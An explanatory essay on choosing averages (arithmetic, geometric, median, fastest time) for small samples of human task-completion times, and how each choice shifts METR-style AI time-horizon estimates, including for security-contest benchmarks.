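Timed attempts are expensive, so evaluators usually have only a few per task to combine into one figure. If five people took 20, 35, 50, 90 and 240 minutes, for example, the arithmetic mean would be 87 minutes, the geometric mean about 60 and the median 50. These are correct estimates of different quantities.

The arithmetic mean estimates the expected time for one run. If people like these five do the task 100 times, the work will take about 145 hours (100 × 87 minutes). Multiplying the median by 100 would give an estimate of only 83 hours.

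The median is the time that half of people beat. It suits questions about a single run, such as whether a colleague will probably finish within the hour.

The geometric mean is the average of the times on a log scale, so one person who takes twice as long as the geometric mean and another who takes half as long cancel out. If the times are lognormal, the geometric mean of a small sample also estimates the population median.

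### Sensitivity to a single run

If the slowest of the five people had taken 480 minutes instead of 240, the arithmetic mean would rise from 87 to 135 minutes and the geometric mean from about 60 to 69, while the median would stay at 50. The geometric mean would rise by 15% because doubling one of five times multiplies it by the fifth root of 2, which is about 1.15.

Doubling any one of the five times has the same effect on the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore limits the influence of very slow runs but is quite sensitive to very fast ones. If the fastest person had guessed the answer after 2 minutes instead of working for 20, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 83 minutes, but the geometric mean would fall to 38. This could matter for METR's data, because METR's payment scheme encouraged quick guesses and METR counts a lucky guess as a success.

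The geometric mean also gives the same answer, 60 minutes here, whether an analyst averages times or speeds. The five people work at 3, 1.7, 1.2, 0.67 and 0.25 tasks per hour, which averages 1.37 tasks per hour, or 44 minutes per task. The 44 minutes (the harmonic mean of the times) is the average time per task for a team whose members all work full days on tasks like this one, because the fast people then do most of the tasks. The arithmetic mean of 87 minutes is the average if everyone does the task once. The geometric mean is not the average time per task in either situation.

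### The gap between mean and median

If times are lognormal, a person's time is M · exp(σz), where M is the median and z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The arithmetic mean is then M times the average value of exp(σz), which is

∫ exp(σz) · exp(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = exp(σ²/2)

This holds because σz − z²/2 equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The factor exp(σ²/2) does not depend on z, so it can move outside the integral. The remaining integral is the area under a bell curve centred on σ, which is 1.

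So the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. For the σ of 0.47 that fits Prechelt's typical group, the mean is 12% above the median. For METR's σ of 0.78 it is 36% above, and for a σ of 1 it is 65% above. With a σ of 0.78, about 65% of runs take less time than the mean.

In METR's own data, the arithmetic mean is only about 25% above the geometric mean, possibly because METR has so few runs per task. The ratio of one person's time to the geometric mean of the sample is exp[σ(zᵢ − z̄)], where z̄ is the average of the n values of z. Because z̄ includes zᵢ, the difference zᵢ − z̄ has a variance of 1 − 1/n instead of 1. The same integral therefore gives a ratio of exp[(σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)] between the arithmetic and geometric means, or a gap of 26% for four runs.

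But METR's times may also have a shorter right tail than a lognormal distribution, because METR left out failed attempts and stopped paying after 8 hours. That would reduce the gap too, and the published figures don't show how much of the reduction comes from each cause.

#### Effect on time horizons

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a model in which an agent's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's 50% horizon, h. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the length assigned to every task rose by 25%, β would stay the same and both horizons would rise by 25%.

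METR originally gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Changing the average would raise that by 25%, to about 6 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the choice of average is a minor part of the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a doubling time of 131 days for the horizons of leading models since 2023. At that pace, horizons grow by 25% in about six weeks.

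Switching to arithmetic means would increase the lengths assigned to many of METR's medium-length tasks but leave those of most of its longest tasks unchanged. Lengths that come from an expert's estimate or a single run would stay the same, and most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths.

### Precision with few runs

The logarithm of the geometric mean of n times is the average of their logarithms, so its standard deviation is σ/√n. In 80% of samples, the geometric mean lies within a factor of exp(1.28σ/√n) of the true one. With a σ of 0.78, this factor is 2.7 for one run, 1.8 for three and 1.4 for ten.

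If all four of METR's usual attempts succeed, the factor is 1.6, so a task labelled as one hour could easily have a true typical time of 40 or 90 minutes. Getting within a factor of 1.25 would take about 20 attempts, and getting within a factor of 1.1 would take about 110.

The table assumes lognormal times with a σ of 0.78. Its last two columns show how close each average comes to the true median in 80% of samples.

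| Runs | Expected gap between arithmetic and geometric mean | Geometric mean within a factor of | Sample median within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 28% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 31% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 34% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

These ranges cover only chance differences in who did the task and how well they worked that day. If the people who fail would have taken longer than the others to finish, leaving them out makes the average too low, however many runs there are.

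An analyst who doesn't know σ has to estimate it from the same few times, which makes the result less certain. Sauro's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* gives an example with six times between 45 and 135 seconds. Their geometric mean is 68 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 101. The interval extends 22 seconds below the mean and 33 above it, a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

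For the five people in the invented example, the same method gives a 95% interval of 18 to 194 minutes around the geometric mean of 60. Using METR's σ of 0.78, which comes from many tasks, would narrow the interval to 30 to 118 minutes. Part of the narrowing comes from METR's σ being lower than the five people's own σ of 0.95, but most comes from not having to estimate σ from five numbers. The narrower interval is valid only if this task has about the same σ as the others.

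### Choosing an average for small samples

People often report the median because completion times are skewed. The median doesn't depend on how far away the other times are, so a very slow run has little effect on it, but this also discards information. With five lognormal times, the median's typical error on a log scale is about 20% larger than that of the geometric mean, and in large samples it is 25% larger.

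#### Bias in the sample median

The sample median also has a bias that depends on the number of runs. *Another Warning About Median Reaction Time* recounts that Miller warned about this bias in 1988 for reaction times. If one condition of an experiment has fewer trials than another, comparing their medians can produce a difference where none exists.

The same would happen with completion times. With a σ of 0.78, the median of three times is on average about 15% above the true median, and the median of nine times about 5% above it. If one task had three runs and an equally long task had nine, the first would look about 9% longer on average. The geometric mean has a smaller upward bias, 11% for three runs and 3% for nine.

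With an odd number of runs, the sample median is too high exactly as often as it is too low. It is biased upward because, measured in minutes, the high errors are larger than the low ones. For lognormal times, the errors balance out on a log scale. METR's horizon calculation uses the logarithm of task length, so Miller's objection matters little there. The better reason to avoid the median is its larger random error.

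Analysts can also remove most of the bias with a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed times. But this can't work well when there are only three or four observations.

#### Tests on usability data

Usability researchers, who time people using websites and other software, also work with small samples and skewed times. Cordes simulated skewed completion times in *The effects of running fewer subjects on time‐on‐task measures* (1993) and found that the sample mean estimated the population mean more accurately than the sample median estimated the population median. Cordes therefore preferred the mean, except when data are missing, which makes the mean too low.

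This preference depends on how much people vary. In large lognormal samples, the mean has a smaller percentage error than the median only if σ is below about 0.92. METR's σ of 0.78 is under that limit, but the Grant and Sackman data, with a σ of about 1, would be over it. The comparison also doesn't settle which quantity to estimate, because a precise estimate of the mean is little use to an evaluator who wants to know the median.

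In 2010, Sauro and Lewis asked which average of a small sample comes closest to the population median. They ran simulations with data from 61 usability tasks that many people had done. On average, the geometric mean had 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median.

They also tried the harmonic mean, the trimmed mean and the Winsorized mean, which all did worse than the sample median. For lognormal times, the harmonic mean is too low by a factor of exp(σ²/2). The trimmed mean drops the most extreme times, and the Winsorized mean replaces them with less extreme ones.

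The geometric mean has a modest but useful advantage over the median. Reducing random error by 13% normally takes about a third more participants, so the geometric mean of four runs is about as precise as the median of five. The result also fits the theory well, which predicts that for exactly lognormal times the error on a log scale would fall by about 8% with four people and 20% in large samples.

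In most usability studies the tasks take minutes and the participants are ordinary users, so the 13% may not hold for professionals doing long tasks. The general result probably still holds, because it depends mainly on the times being roughly lognormal.

#### Samples of more than 25 people

Lewis and Sauro (2016), in *Excel and R Companion to the Second Edition*, recommend the geometric mean for samples of fewer than 25 people and the median for larger ones. One of their examples has ten task times between 94 and 298 seconds, with an arithmetic mean of 159, a median of 127 and a geometric mean of 146. Another has 30 task times, with a median of 118 seconds and a geometric mean of 122, so the choice between the two makes little difference there.

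The geometric mean can be a better estimate of the population median than the sample median is for ten people, but a worse one for thirty. If times were exactly lognormal, the geometric mean would always be better. But suppose σ is 0.5 and the geometric mean of the whole population is 8% above its median, because the times are not quite lognormal. A larger sample reduces the random error of both averages but not this 8% difference, so the sample median becomes the better estimate at about 25 people.

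The exact limit therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, and 25 is only a rule of thumb. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, says more cautiously that the median "works fine" above 25. Tests of AI agents almost never have that many runs per task, so the recommendation for small samples applies to them.

### METR's case for the geometric mean

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the baseliners' times are roughly lognormal and because it predicts AI models' success better than the arithmetic mean does. The lognormal distribution would explain the better prediction if very slow runs are mostly due to the person, for example because a baseliner didn't know a tool or got stuck on a detail. One such run can double the arithmetic mean even though the task is no harder for an AI agent.

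The geometric mean also gives less noisy task lengths, which matters because noise obscures the relationship between length and success. The horizon calculation uses log task lengths, and with four runs and a σ of 0.78, the logarithm of the arithmetic mean varies about 12% more from sample to sample than that of the geometric mean.

Still, the geometric mean can be the best label for METR's purpose, which is to sort tasks by how hard they are for agents, and yet be a poor estimate of how much human time they take. METR describes its conventions for human times as judgement calls and considers consistency most important. Consistency is enough for measuring a trend, because a constant factor cancels out, but not for estimating how many hours of human work an agent could replace.

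### Budgets and slow runs

Geometric means give totals that are too low for budgeting. Suppose a company has 200 different tasks, each with a geometric mean of one hour and a σ of 0.78. The geometric means add up to 200 hours, but the expected total is 271 hours. Having more tasks makes an overrun more certain, because the time saved on fast runs doesn't make up for the time lost on very slow ones.

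With a σ of 0.78, the slower half of the runs accounts for 78% of the total hours, and the slowest tenth accounts for 31%. A manager could save more time by helping people who are stuck than by speeding up typical runs.

If a small sample of n times is lognormal and σ is known from other tasks, the best estimate of the arithmetic mean may be the geometric mean multiplied by exp[(σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)]. For the five people in the example and a σ of 0.78, this gives 76 minutes, compared with 87 for the sample's own arithmetic mean. The estimate is less sensitive to one extreme run, but it relies on the times being lognormal in the far tail, where the data are weakest.

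Failed attempts also add to the time spent per accepted solution. If one attempt in three fails and failures take as long as successes, each accepted solution takes 1.5 times the mean. A task with a typical time of 60 minutes and a mean of 81 minutes then takes about two hours per accepted solution. METR's one-hour label would be accurate as the typical time of a successful run, but it would be only about half of the total time per accepted solution.

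The other objection to the geometric mean is that slow runs may contain useful information about the task. Suppose five people each need 60 minutes for one task. On a second task, four of them need 42 minutes and the fifth falls into a trap and needs 240. Both tasks have a geometric mean of about 60 minutes, but the arithmetic mean of the second is 82. An AI agent might fall into the same trap, and the geometric mean gives less weight to the run that shows this.

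The arithmetic mean can't show whether a slow run was caused by a trap in the task or by a tired baseliner. When one run out of five is slow, it is usually better to look at the recording to find out why. If the same problem caught several people, reporting σ or the slowest time alongside the average would give readers more information than switching to another average.

### Use of the averages in 2026

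Research that builds on METR's task lengths also depends on METR's choice of average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the human times for 96 tasks to estimate how much of AI research consists of long tasks. It assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that still requires humans.

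The paper weights tasks by the hours they take, so the arithmetic mean is the appropriate average. If the arithmetic mean were 36% higher than the geometric mean on every task, k would not change, because all the lengths would grow by the same factor. The choice of mean would matter if people's times varied more on longer tasks. For example, if σ were 0.5 on one-hour tasks and 1.0 on eight-hour tasks, the arithmetic means would be 1.1 and 13.2 hours, a ratio of nearly 12 instead of 8. If that pattern held across the range, k would fall to about 1.1, and each doubling would automate 54% of the remaining work.

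METR found no clear sign of such a pattern, though it has few recorded times for long tasks. In the paper's simulations, knowing k exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about its main question, whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware and human labour. The choice of average is therefore unlikely to change the paper's conclusion.

A bigger problem for other researchers is that they can't tell how reliable an average is when only one figure per task is published. A 2026 forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyses the horizon data and treats the human times as exactly known, because not all the raw data were available. Its credible intervals (the ranges likely to contain the true values) are therefore too narrow, as the post notes. Such an analysis treats a label based on one run the same as a label based on ten, although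 the first could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 and the second by only 1.4. Publishing the individual times, including those of failed attempts, would let researchers account for this difference and calculate whichever average their question requires.

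## Taking the fastest time as the length of a task

Most of what goes wrong during an attempt at a task makes the attempt slower. Someone who answers emails, follows a misleading error message or has never used the required tool spends time that has little to do with the task itself. Taking the fastest of several attempts removes most of this extra time. Programmers often time code this way, repeating the measurement and keeping the lowest result, because other activity on the computer usually only adds time.

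The minimum is also less affected by missing slow runs. Leaving out people who give up after eight hours makes the average too low but doesn't change the minimum, because they would not have been the fastest.

The fastest time therefore seems a good measure of what a well-suited expert can do. In the invented example of five people, the fastest took 20 minutes, so the task can be done in 20 minutes.

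However, luck can also make a person faster, for example when their first guess is right. Suppose ten people do a task with a median of 60 minutes and a σ of 0.78. The fastest typically takes 18 minutes. If half the variance is due to lasting differences between people, only half of that lead, on a log scale, should carry over to the next task. That person would then typically take about 33 minutes on another task of the same length, so the 18 minutes reflect luck as well as skill.

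### The fastest of n people

The main defect of the minimum is that it falls as more people try the task. If times are lognormal with median M, then

ln(fastest time) = ln M + σ · z

where z is the smallest of n random numbers from the standard bell curve. For two people, the average of z is easy to work out. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. The average of two such random numbers is zero in the long run. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the distance between them is √2 · √(2/π), or 1.13, on average. Half of that is 0.56, so the average of z is −0.56. With a median of 60 minutes and a σ of 0.78, the typical fastest time is 60 · exp(−0.78 × 0.56), or 39 minutes.

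For larger groups, the average of z is

∫ z · n · φ(z) · [1 − Φ(z)]ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of it below z. The last factor is the chance that the other n − 1 people are all slower. The average comes to −0.85 for three people, −1.16 for five, −1.54 for ten and −2.51 for a hundred.

The table shows the typical (geometric mean) fastest time, in minutes, on a task with a median of 60 minutes.

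| People | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.78 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 39 | 34 |
| 3 | 39 | 31 | 26 |
| 5 | 34 | 24 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 18 | 13 |
| 100 | 17 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The bottom rows are probably too low for real tasks, because some steps, such as reading the instructions, take everyone about the same time. If these steps take 10 of the 60 minutes and only the other 50 vary, with a σ of 0.78, the fastest of a thousand people typically takes 14 minutes instead of 4.8.

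The fastest time on a task tends to fall as more people attempt it, so fastest times can't be used to compare tasks timed by different numbers of people. Suppose ten people do a task with a median of 60 minutes, and three people do one with a median of 40 minutes. With a σ of 0.78, the typical fastest times are 18 and 21 minutes, so the shorter task looks longer. Group size also affects the slowest-to-fastest ratio, such as the famous 28:1, and TasteVal's comparison of AI with the best human attempt on each task.

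Even when the same number of people do every task, the tasks on which people differ more look shorter if judged by the fastest time. If the typical person needs an hour for each of two tasks, but σ is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, the typical fastest times among five people are 34 and 19 minutes.

The fastest time is also a less precise measure than the geometric mean. For samples of four lognormal times, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 40% larger for the fastest time than for the geometric mean.

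### First-solve times in security contests

Capture-the-flag contests are the main source of fastest times from large groups. Teams compete to solve security challenges, often over several days, and the first team to solve a challenge typically gets extra points or a prize. That team's time is called the first-solve time, or first blood.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, measured the difficulty of 40 challenges from professional-level contests by their first-solve times, which range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Without step-by-step guidance, none of the eight AI models they tested solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solves all 40 challenges at the first attempt, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

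The contests did not all publish first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them in different ways.

| Contest | Challenges used | Teams | Source of the first-solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solution among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF, two years | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from the release of each challenge |
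| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Inferred from the organisers' messages |

The HackTheBox figures may be too high, because a team that solved one challenge very quickly but failed another is not among the eight. The HKCert figures are rough. For one challenge, the organisers announced after 32 minutes that ten teams had solved it, so the first team must have finished earlier. For the other, the announcement came 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. Zhang and colleagues assumed the organisers had released this easy challenge after 4 hours, and recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the recorded time should be more than five times as long.

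#### Why first-solve times can be too short or too long

A first-solve time is shorter than the working time of one typical professional, partly because it is the fastest of hundreds or thousands of results and the strongest teams include some of the best people in the field. A team can also give each challenge to the member who knows the subject best. If five members work on the same challenge for an hour, the contest records one hour for up to five hours of work.

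The fastest time can also be longer than the work took, because the clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on something else. If a team spends 90 minutes on other challenges and then solves a new one in 20, its time for the new one is 110 minutes. In one contest Anthropic describes, the researcher responsible for launching Claude started it 32 minutes late, so a challenge that Claude solved in 10 minutes would have a contest time of 42 minutes.

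Parallel work reduces such delays. If team members each start on a different challenge, the times of the first solutions are close to one person's working time. The delays also matter less when many teams take part, because at least one team will probably start with any given challenge. They matter more for the HackTheBox figures, which come from only eight teams that each had to get through the whole contest.

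For easy challenges, the features that shorten the time almost certainly have a larger effect than those that lengthen it. The two-minute challenge would take most professionals longer than two minutes. For the hardest challenges, it is unclear which effect is larger. A team that needed almost 25 hours probably slept or worked on other challenges during that time, but it may also have had several people on the problem.

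First-solve times from more recent contests no longer measure how long people take, because AI agents now take part. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that an agent called CAI solved one challenge first, 4 minutes ahead of a human team. In a 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 finishers used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

### Effect on time horizons for security tasks

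In mid-2025, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to 552 offensive security tasks from five benchmarks. The best models had a 50% success rate on 6-minute tasks, compared with tasks of about 60 minutes in METR's study of software tasks.

Only the 40 Cybench tasks had recorded human times, and these were first-solve times. Peters used Cybench tasks as reference points to estimate the length of 150 tasks from two other contest-based benchmarks. The remaining tasks were terminal commands that take up to 4 minutes. The lengths of all the longer tasks, including those around the 6-minute horizon, were therefore based directly or indirectly on first-solve times.

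A reader objected that these times are the fastest in a group, not the time a typical expert takes. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low horizons, and had already said in the original study that it might explain a large part of the gap.

An effect of this size is plausible, because with a σ of 0.78, the fastest of about 400 equally skilled people typically needs a tenth as long as the median person, and most of the contests had more teams than that. First-solve times may not explain the whole gap, though, since the contest clock also lengthens some of them. Peters suggested that security tasks may be harder for AI than software tasks of the same length, because they involve long exploration with little feedback and a single wrong step can ruin an attack. Each model also had only one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls on the contest tasks.

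First-solve times could also affect the estimated pace of progress. Peters found that horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019. If the contest tasks are ten times as long as labelled but the short terminal tasks are labelled correctly, the horizons of the newest models would rise tenfold and those of the oldest would stay the same. The doubling time would then fall to about four months.

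Peters later helped found Lyptus Research. Its 2026 study found that the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.2 hours (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). This is 32 times the horizon in the first study. The Decoder reports that the new study found the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or grown about fourfold in a year. The two studies were less than a year apart, so most of the increase must come from changes in method. Better human times from the ten security experts probably account for some of it, but the tasks and the budget for each AI attempt also changed.

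### Times of typical contestants

Contest data can also show how long a typical participant takes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) uses results from Cyber Apocalypse 2025, a HackTheBox contest, and finds that AI could solve challenges that take the median participant about an hour. It also calculates a horizon from the top 1% of human teams.

The choice of group could greatly change the result. If teams' times are lognormal with a σ of 0.78, a typical team in the fastest 1% takes about one seventh as long as the median team. A horizon of one hour based on the median team's time would then be about 8 minutes if based on the top 1%. That is close to Peters's 6 minutes, although the tasks and AI agents were different, and a team's rank depends on both its speed and how many challenges it solves.

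The median participant is also hard to define. Only 3,994 of the 8,129 registered teams solved at least one challenge. Since more than half solved none, there is no median time across all registered teams. An evaluator has to choose a smaller group, such as the teams that solved a given challenge. But fewer and stronger teams solve the harder challenges, so the median time among solvers rises less with difficulty than the time an average team would need.

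*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) also shows that an AI's measured lead depends on how many of the top human teams it is compared with. CAI scored 1,846 points per hour on its way to 10,000 points, 37% faster than the average of the top five teams and 76% faster than the average of the top ten.

Averaging everyone's times doesn't give a reliable task length if the recorded times include breaks. *AIRTBench* (2025) compares AI agents with average human solve times, which reach 2,440 hours for one challenge. That is more than a year of full-time work, so it presumably includes long periods when people were doing something else. An easier challenge has an average of 41.6 hours, although 82% of the people who tried it succeeded and the AI models that solved it took about a minute. Long breaks would affect a first-solve time less, which is an advantage when only contest timestamps are available.

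The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) times experts itself instead of using contest times. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI has measured human times for over a third of its security tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It acknowledges that other experts might be faster or slower, and it has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks.

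### METR's checks with the best and worst baselines

Kwa and colleagues at METR also tested how much their choice of the geometric mean matters by repeating their analysis with only the fastest baseline on each task, and then with only the slowest. They limited both checks to tasks with at least two baselines. They describe their results as largely robust to these and other checks, but give no separate figures for these two. They ran the checks on a slightly different version of the data and analysis than in the final paper.

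The horizons must have changed considerably. With four runs per task and a σ of 0.78, the fastest time is typically 2.2 times shorter than the median, and the slowest is 2.2 times longer. If every task had four runs, the horizons would change by about the same factor but the doubling time would hardly change, so "largely robust" probably refers to the trend.

The trend could change if longer tasks have fewer baselines. Suppose five people complete a one-hour task and two complete an eight-hour task. The fastest times would typically be 24 minutes and 5.2 hours, so the second task would look 13 times as long as the first instead of 8 times. Progress would look faster, and a true doubling time of 7 months would appear as 5.7 months. Using the slowest times would give about 9 months. Kwa and colleagues' description suggests that the actual changes were smaller, but the figures would be useful.

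### Better ways to measure expert speed

To estimate how fast a good expert can be, an evaluator can fix the group size instead of using the observed minimum. If some tasks have two times and others have ten, the evaluator can calculate the typical fastest time of two people for every task. In the example with times of 20, 35, 50, 90 and 240 minutes, the faster person took 20 minutes in four of the ten possible pairs, 35 in three, 50 in two and 90 in one. The geometric mean of these ten values is 33 minutes. Using the same group size makes tasks with different numbers of runs comparable, as long as σ is about the same on each.

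The people timed also have to match the skill level and team size in the definition of task length. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines its hacking horizon by the time a top professional team of five would take. First-solve times don't directly measure that team's time, because they come from the fastest of many teams of varying sizes.

A percentile is often a better choice than the fastest time because it doesn't systematically fall as more people take part. The 10th percentile, for example, is the time that only one person in ten beats. In a contest with hundreds of solutions, it is easy to calculate and hardly depends on one lucky team, but with only a few people it is hard to estimate. On average, a quarter of the population would beat the fastest of three people, and a tenth would beat the fastest of nine. So it takes at least nine people for the fastest time to be a reasonable estimate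 of the 10th percentile.

With a smaller sample, the 10th percentile has to be estimated from a fitted distribution. If times are lognormal, it is the geometric mean multiplied by exp(−1.28σ). For a task with a geometric mean of 60 minutes and a σ of 0.78, that is 22 minutes. If σ is known from other tasks, this estimate is more precise than the observed minimum because it uses all the runs.

The same approach can convert a fastest time back into a median, but it works badly for large contests because the estimate depends heavily on σ. Suppose a thousand equally skilled people try a challenge and the first solve comes after 11 minutes. The median would be 56 minutes if σ is 0.5, about 2 hours 20 minutes if it is 0.78, and 4 hours 40 minutes if it is 1. These figures also ignore teamwork and time spent on other challenges.

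A full record of when each team solved each challenge would be much more useful than the first-solve time alone. Peters had hoped to collect such records from contest websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible.

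## What a completion time says about how difficult a task is

Renaming a variable by hand in several hundred files might take six hours, and almost anyone who starts will finish. A puzzle might take ten minutes for the one person in five who sees the trick, while the other four give up. If we measure difficulty by the times of people who succeeded, the renaming is 36 times as hard as the puzzle, even though people are much more likely to fail at the puzzle.

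### Time needed and chance of failure

Researchers who study response times in educational tests distinguish how long a question takes from how difficult it is, meaning how likely people are to get it wrong. Adding up a long column of numbers, for example, takes a lot of time but isn't difficult. In an extension of his lognormal model, van der Linden gave each question separate parameters for time and difficulty, and each person separate parameters for speed and ability.

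An average completion time can't show how often people fail or how much their times vary. The table compares two invented tasks, a routine data-cleaning job and a debugging puzzle, that have the same geometric mean time. It assumes lognormal times, in minutes.

| | Routine job (σ = 0.2) | Puzzle (σ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 60 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 61 | 123 |
| Typical fastest of five people | 48 | 15 |
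| Typical slowest of five people | 76 | 242 |
| Share of people who need more than 2 hours | under 0.1% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of those who finish within 2 hours | 60 | 34 |

The puzzle's arithmetic mean time is twice that of the routine job, but its fastest time is only a third as long. Typical and fastest times can also rank tasks in opposite orders. If the puzzle typically took two hours instead of one, it would typically take longer than the routine job, but the fastest of five people would still finish it in about 30 minutes, compared with 48 for the routine job.

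When σ is large, a deadline causes more people to fail. With a two-hour limit, more than a quarter of the people would fail the puzzle and almost nobody would fail the routine job. An evaluator who averaged only the successful times would label the puzzle a 34-minute task, which would make it appear easier than the routine job even though more people fail it.

σ doesn't measure difficulty either. Times on an easy task can vary widely because some people know the tool and others have to look up how to use it. Estimating the chance of failure requires counting how many people fail.

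In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, METR tried to combine time and failure in one number by lengthening the human times for tasks that people often failed. People completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, so METR divided the benchmark's human times by 0.72.

The adjustment can be much larger. For a 15-question school mathematics contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. Dividing each time by the chance of success would make the last question about 49 times as long as the first, mostly because of the lower chance of success.

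Dividing by the success rate assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of succeeding. That is reasonable when failures come from careless mistakes, but not when someone will never find the insight the task requires.

### The formula behind the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues borrowed their method from item response theory, which testing specialists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together, from who answered what correctly. Kwa and colleagues changed one part of it. Instead of estimating a task's difficulty from the results, they set it equal to the logarithm of the human time:

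p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

Here p is the chance that an agent succeeds, and t is the human time for the task, which METR calculates as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The agent's time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The expression is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the part in square brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

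METR reports that β averaged roughly 0.6 on its original tasks, using logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

This method has two advantages: it gives an agent's ability in minutes, and one agent's horizon doesn't depend on how other agents did. Its drawback is that it treats all tasks with the same human time as equally difficult, so the formula predicts the same success rate for a routine job and a puzzle that takes equally long.

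Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. METR has each agent attempt a task several times. If the formula were right and the attempts were independent, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83%. An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore do some one-hour tasks reliably and fails others almost every time, rather than having an even chance on each.

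#### What a different average would change

An error that multiplies all completion times by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor but leaves the doubling time unchanged, so it has little effect on forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, horizons start at 39 minutes, the horizon of OpenAI's o1, and double every 218 days, reaching one month of working time after 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, they would reach one month 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

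Changing the average multiplies t by a different factor for each task, because σ differs between tasks. Switching to the arithmetic mean would multiply t by 1.02 for the routine job and by 2.05 for the puzzle. Using the fastest time instead would make the factor also depend on how many people did each task.

Such changes reorder the tasks, so both h and β can change. If the new order matches what agents find difficult less closely, the fitted curve becomes flatter. This gives a way to test different averages, and it is partly why METR prefers the geometric mean.

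### How well human time predicts AI success

On METR's original tasks, human time predicted AI success well. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their AI models on each task and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in those averages (R² ≈ 0.8).

Part of this correlation comes from the huge range of task lengths, since models predictably do better on three-second questions than on eight-hour projects. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, chelsea, calculated R² separately for each group of tasks and got 0.48 for HCAST, 0.27 for the tasks that take seconds and 0.01 for RE-Bench. The RE-Bench figure is uninformative because those tasks all have nearly the same length. HCAST is a fairer test because its tasks range from one minute to 30 hours, and within it human time leaves about half of the variation in difficulty unexplained. HCAST's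 narrower range alone would reduce an R² of 0.8 to about 0.6 if task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale.

A task's difficulty also depends on what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored tasks on 16 features, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes while the agent works. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

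Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line relating log human time to difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve may be flat there because people spend much of their time on short tasks reading instructions, which adds time but doesn't make the task harder for an AI.

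#### Strong and weak relationships on other benchmarks

METR found a strong relationship between a task's length and its difficulty on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and a weak one on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of the questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

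The video result uses the length of the video instead of the time a person needs, which may be only a few minutes for an hour-long video if the person can skip through it. METR therefore also tried counting only the parts of a video that matter for the question, using another benchmark and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, but still found no clear relationship.

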